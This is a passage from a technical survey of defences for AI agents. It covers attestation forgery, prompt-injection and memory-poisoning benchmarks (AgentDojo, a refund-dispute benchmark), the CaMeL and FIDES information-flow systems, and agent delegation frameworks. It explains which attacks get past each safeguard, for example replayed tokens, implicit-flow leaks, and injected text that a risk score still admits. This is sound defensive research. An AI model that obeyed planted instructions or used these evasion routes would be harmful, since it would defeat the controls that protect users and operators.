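Forged reports are especially serious because the key server relies on these reports when it releases the database password. Intel acknowledges that WireTap and Battering RAM could expose the keys that SGX uses to sign reports. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key, and sign a report for a gateway that has no protection. If the company's key server accepted reports from any genuine Intel chip, a key from one poorly guarded server anywhere could be enough to obtain the password. Intel advises customers to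 consider a machine's physical security, and says that owners can use certificates to show which machines are theirs. The company's key server should therefore accept reports only from machines that its cloud provider has identified with such certificates, and only if they run patched firmware.

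## How much does each layer stop when tested?

Researchers usually test policy rules, signatures and attestation against different attacks, so the results don't show what one layer adds to another. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tests six combinations of these layers with the same requests.

### The same requests under six configurations

Ali and colleagues generated 2,000 requests, each a record with fields such as the caller's role, the tool and the data the request would access. Of these, 1,093 were attacks from eight families, including prompt injection, tool abuse and compromised credentials, and 555 were legitimate requests that a system should permit. The other 352 were harmless but broke a rule, for example by asking for a tool outside the caller's role, so a system should refuse them too.

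The full system carries out a request *x* only if

*A*(*x*) ∧ *P*(*x*) ∧ *V*(*x*) ∧ (*R*(*x*) ≤ 75).

*A* means that the credential's signature is valid, and *V* that the program due to run the action has passed attestation. *P* means that the request obeys four fixed rules:

- The caller's role allows the tool.
- Only administrators may use restricted data.
- The data belongs to the caller's own organization (tenant binding).
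- A delegated request has a trust value *t* of at least 0.65.

*R* is a risk score from 0 to 100. The simpler configurations leave out some of these checks.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests denied | Median delay | 95% of requests took at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based control | 737 (67.43%) | 0% | 0.17 µs | 0.25 µs |
| The same, with tenant binding | 790 (72.28%) | 0% | 0.25 µs | 0.29 µs |
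| External policy and risk score | 815 (74.57%) | 4.68% | 0.46 µs | 0.54 µs |
| Policy and credential checks | 823 (75.30%) | 4.68% | 0.58 µs | 73 µs |
| Policy and attestation checks | 823 (75.30%) | 4.68% | 0.58 µs | 2.7 µs |
| All checks, with signed records | 823 (75.30%) | 4.68% | 97 µs | 175 µs |

Tenant binding blocked 53 more attacks and denied no legitimate requests. Any well-configured access list can include it. The policy engine blocked another 25 attacks but denied 26 of the 555 legitimate requests, 20 of them because of the trust rule. Over ten sets of generated requests, the policy engine added an average of 2.3 percentage points to tenant binding, and the cryptographic checks added another 0.8.

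The delays exclude time spent on the network and the model. Signatures account for most of the delay, since checking one takes about 67 microseconds, compared with 1.4 microseconds for an attestation report. The median with credential checks stays low because the policy had already refused 1,193 of the 2,000 requests before any signature check. The full system's median is higher because it signs a record of every decision, including refusals. None of these delays would be noticeable in an agent's work.

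### The eight requests that only cryptographic checks caught

The eight extra attacks all used compromised credentials. They requested permitted tools in the right organization and with enough trust, so they satisfied the policy. The signature check rejected all eight. Six carried a token that the attacker had signed with their own key, so the signature did not match the issuer's public key. The other two carried a valid token copied from another request, which failed because a token's signature covers the identifier of the request it belongs to.

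Each of the eight also came with an attestation report for altered software, so the attestation check caught the same eight. This was an artefact of the generator, which gave every request with a bad credential a bad report as well. Ali and colleagues therefore generated these attacks again with the two faults assigned independently. Over ten sets, 92 attacks passed the policy:

- Credential checks alone caught 61.
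- Attestation checks alone caught 58.
- Both together caught all 92.

So 27 attacks had both faults, 34 had only a bad credential, and 31 had only a bad report. Either check alone would have missed about a third of these attacks.

### Does cryptography add little?

The small gain from signatures and attestation, 0.73 percentage points, depends on the mix of attacks that Ali and colleagues chose. Compromised credentials made up 101 of the 1,093 attacks, and the policy missed 8 of those 101. If compromised credentials had made up half of all attacks, signatures and attestation would have added about 4 points.

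The policy's own results also hold only if the caller has already been authenticated. Tenant binding compares the caller's organization with the owner of the data, and in the proposed design the caller's organization comes from a signed token. The test without signature checks took the caller's true organization from the generator instead. In a real system with no authentication, an attacker could claim to belong to the organization that owns the data, and the tenant rule would allow the request.

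The test also left out the situations in which cryptography and hardware should matter most. Ali and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not control the host or the key management service. Their attestation report was an authentication code computed with a shared secret key, without a chip, and their "isolation" step ran in the same process as everything else. The configuration with credential checks also encrypted stored records, but the test included no attempt to read them from storage.

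However, the test also omitted some attacks that would pass the credential check, which makes the results more favourable to cryptography. Someone who stole the issuer's signing key could make tokens that pass. An exact copy of an earlier valid request would also pass, because the prototype's tokens never expire and it keeps no list of those it has seen.

The small increment therefore doesn't measure the overall value of cryptography. But signatures and attestation stopped none of the other 270 attacks that got past the policy, which involved valid credentials and intact software.

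### What AgentDojo adds

Ali and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defences in that test. They also tried their approach on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that other researchers built. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarizing unread emails for a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where it would naturally occur, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the task and the attack succeeded. The first version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), had 97 user tasks and 629 security tests. The version Ali and colleagues used has 949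 pairs of user task and attacker goal.

The gateway built for this test has two rules. Every recipient, account or address in a call that changes something must appear in the user's request or in the organization's directory. High-risk actions, such as deleting files or changing a password, also need a matching word in the user's request.

Without running a model, Ali and colleagues replayed the calls that AgentDojo lists as the correct way to complete each task or reach each attacker's goal, and recorded which ones the gateway refused.

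| Setting | Attackers' goals blocked | User tasks unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 238 of 240 | 40 of 40 |
| Banking | 143 of 144 | 15 of 16 |
| Travel | 79 of 120 | 20 of 20 |
| Slack | 63 of 84 | 16 of 21 |
| Total | 523 of 588 (88.9%) | 91 of 97 |

The replay produced no result for the other 361 pairs, mostly because AgentDojo lists no calls for those goals. It also counted a goal as blocked if the gateway refused any one of the listed calls, although an attacker might have reached the same goal another way.

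Five of the six affected tasks asked the agent to invite someone whose email address it had to look up on a web page. The address was in neither the request nor the directory, so the gateway blocked the invitation. A real agent might have found another way to finish the task or given up.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a live model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, behind a similar system that also forbids dangerous combinations of permitted actions. The model completed 8.6 percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks when a simulated person could approve actions that needed approval, and 13.9 points fewer when the system refused all such actions, which is the result that would apply to an unattended agent.

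Muruaga tested security without relying on the model's judgement by inserting the attacker's call into the agent's work after its first legitimate step. Only 18 of 609 attacks succeeded, and in 14 of those the attacker wanted the same kind of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event. Many of the attacks that got past Ali and colleagues' gateway were similar. In Slack, they sent a phishing link to a real colleague, and in the travel setting they created a calendar event or posted a hotel review.

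### Permitted actions with harmful content

In the main test, five families of attack still worked against the full system.

| Family | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 84 of 145 (57.9%) |
| Conflicting policy rules | 37 of 77 (48.1%) |
| Prompt injection | 96 of 206 (46.6%) |
| Tool abuse | 40 of 192 (20.8%) |
| Data theft | 13 of 130 (10.0%) |

Memory poisoning means planting false information in the notes an agent keeps between tasks. All 270 successful attacks asked for a permitted tool and permitted data in the caller's own organization. Only the risk score could have stopped them:

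*R* = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 20 × (1 − *t*).

A request can go ahead even if the system detects an injection with full certainty and gives it a prompt risk of 100. With the other two risks at 50 and a trust value of 0.8, the score is 35 + 12.5 + 10 + 4 = 61.5, which is below the limit of 75. Lowering the limit to 60 would stop this request and raise the share of blocked attacks from 74.57% to 82.98%, but it would also deny 18.56% of legitimate requests. The percentages of successful attacks shouldn't be taken as real-world rates, because the user risk in these tests was a random number.

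*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for attacks of this kind. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence includes a false claim that company policy adds $175 for repairs. If the agent believes this, it uses the right tool to refund the right person, but the amount is wrong at $1,074.99.

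Across 90 cases and five models, 17.0% of such attacks succeeded without a defence and 15.4% succeeded with Progent, the system of task-specific permissions. Progent rarely blocked harmful calls, because they used a tool the task required and an amount the agent had to find during the task.

Zhang and colleagues define an injection by what its source has the authority to decide. The buyer can say why they want a refund but can't set the amount. For the nightly documentation agent, the company could accept the text of a complaint from a ticket but require the number of failed payments to come from the payment system. To enforce this, the company has to know where each value came from.

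### How CaMeL and FIDES track where data came from

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no outside data. It writes a short program that lists the steps.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable that the planning model can't read.
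3. A second model, which has no tools, does any work that involves reading untrusted text, such as summarizing it.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks these records against a policy, which might forbid emailing private data to someone who may not read it.

For the nightly agent, the program would fetch the tickets, have the second model draft a page, and save it in the documentation folder. A planted ticket couldn't add a step that changes the production code, but it could still influence the draft. The policy could prevent that only by refusing all text from tickets, which would stop the job.

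FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the model choose its steps as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two labels that it attaches to all data. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. New data takes the stricter labels of everything that went into it. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both:

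{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

FIDES also hides untrusted results in variables. The model can open one, but from then on FIDES treats everything the model decides as untrusted and refuses important actions. It can allow a message if all the recipients are permitted to read the contents. A separate model can answer a yes-or-no question about hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker can influence the answer, but one word is unlikely to carry an instruction.

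Both systems can miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sends "yes" if a private file mentions a merger and "no" otherwise. Neither word comes from the file, but the recipient learns whether it mentions a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that information leaks this way if labels follow data but not the choices that depend on it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports further holes in CaMeL's defences and proposes a formally verified interpreter.

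### What tracking costs in finished work

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. But FIDES completed 59.0% of workspace tasks, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary agent, and 47.6% of Slack tasks, compared with 93.3%.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the FIDES team, argues that this comparison unfairly favors the ordinary agent, because a careful company would require approval before every important action by an agent without tracking. The paper therefore counts the tasks that agents could complete without any approval. It also introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the policies so it can take them into account when planning. The table shows AgentDojo results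 with GPT-5.

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The first column matters most for an unattended agent. Prudentia completed about as many tasks alone as the ordinary agent did with a person approving its actions. It cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for a simpler agent with labels.

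CaMeL also stops nearly all injections in AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the benchmark's tools among several agents and tested five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The remaining attacks worked because one agent pasted untrusted text into its instructions to another, whose planning model then treated that text as a user's request. No attack succeeded once the agents passed untrusted text separately from instructions. CaMeL made less difference for the newest models, because without it only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. However, attackers who adapt to a model succeed more often than a benchmark's fixed attacks.

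On another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Evidence is mixed on whether CaMeL hinders better models less. The smaller loss for those two models suggests that it does, but *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL did much worse with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5. The paper also cites a result of 0% on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend on what the agent discovers along the way. CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before the agent makes those discoveries.

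The refund benchmark shows the same problem. The table gives averages for the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, the newest of which are several versions old.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| A model that removes suspicious text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
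| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

CaMeL allows few successful attacks partly because it finishes so few tasks, which gives it few chances to issue a wrong refund. The model that removes suspicious text balances security and task completion better but offers no guarantee. It was good at finding planted instructions, and only 2.4% of them succeeded, but 12.1% of false factual claims did. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off on newly written attacks. CaMeL completed 27.5% of tasks and 2.5% of attacks on it succeeded, while the filter PromptArmor completed 90% of tasks and 7.5% of attacks succeeded.

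CaMeL also uses many more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. In Stanley and colleagues' AgentDojo runs, it produced about 1.01 million output tokens, compared with 0.04 million for an unprotected agent. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, the whole run would have cost about $39 with CaMeL and under $7 with the unprotected agent, although the two agents used different models. FIDES can cost more than CaMeL when an agent operates a desktop computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a total cost of $76.07 for FIDES and $5.40 for CaMeL on 17 such tasks.

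A fixed plan suits the nightly agent better than most agents because its steps hardly change. But the agent also runs scripts, which are hard to track. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified check based on CaMeL on an agent that writes its own shell commands, and about as many attacks succeeded with the check as without it.

### Which requirements do existing agent systems meet?

Most developers start with much less than the full system that Ali and colleagues tested. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) sets out eight requirements for agents that pass authority to other agents, assuming an attacker fully controls what the model writes. It then examines what three popular agent frameworks and MCP's authorization rules provide by default.

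| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every agent's authority to a person | No | Partly |
| Narrow authority at each delegation | No | No |
| Tie each credential to one program | No | Partly |
| Use short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Make revocation take effect promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident record | No | No |
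| Enforce limits outside the model | No | Partly |

The three frameworks meet none of the requirements, but none claims to be an authorization system, and developers can add these protections themselves. The evidence also varies by system, because Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. The MCP ratings are the least certain because a second table in the same paper gives different ones for replacing keys, revocation and records.

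That second table compares nine standards and token designs, including OAuth, DPoP, macaroons and Biscuit. None meets all eight requirements. By the paper's ratings, even all nine combined would only partly provide prompt revocation and complete records.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents, so they have an interest in finding gaps. They also built a small broker that combines short-lived, narrowing tokens with checks outside the model. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it held a broad bearer token. This difference follows largely from the design, because the simulation gave each sub-agent a small task and the broker allowed nothing else. The broker also rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens, as any sound signature check would.

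A more useful test gave the attacker both a stolen token and the ability to pose as the program it belonged to, and the broker accepted the token. Tying a credential to a program therefore protects the credential only as well as the system can verify which program is calling. Attestation is meant to do this, but Ali and colleagues could only simulate it.
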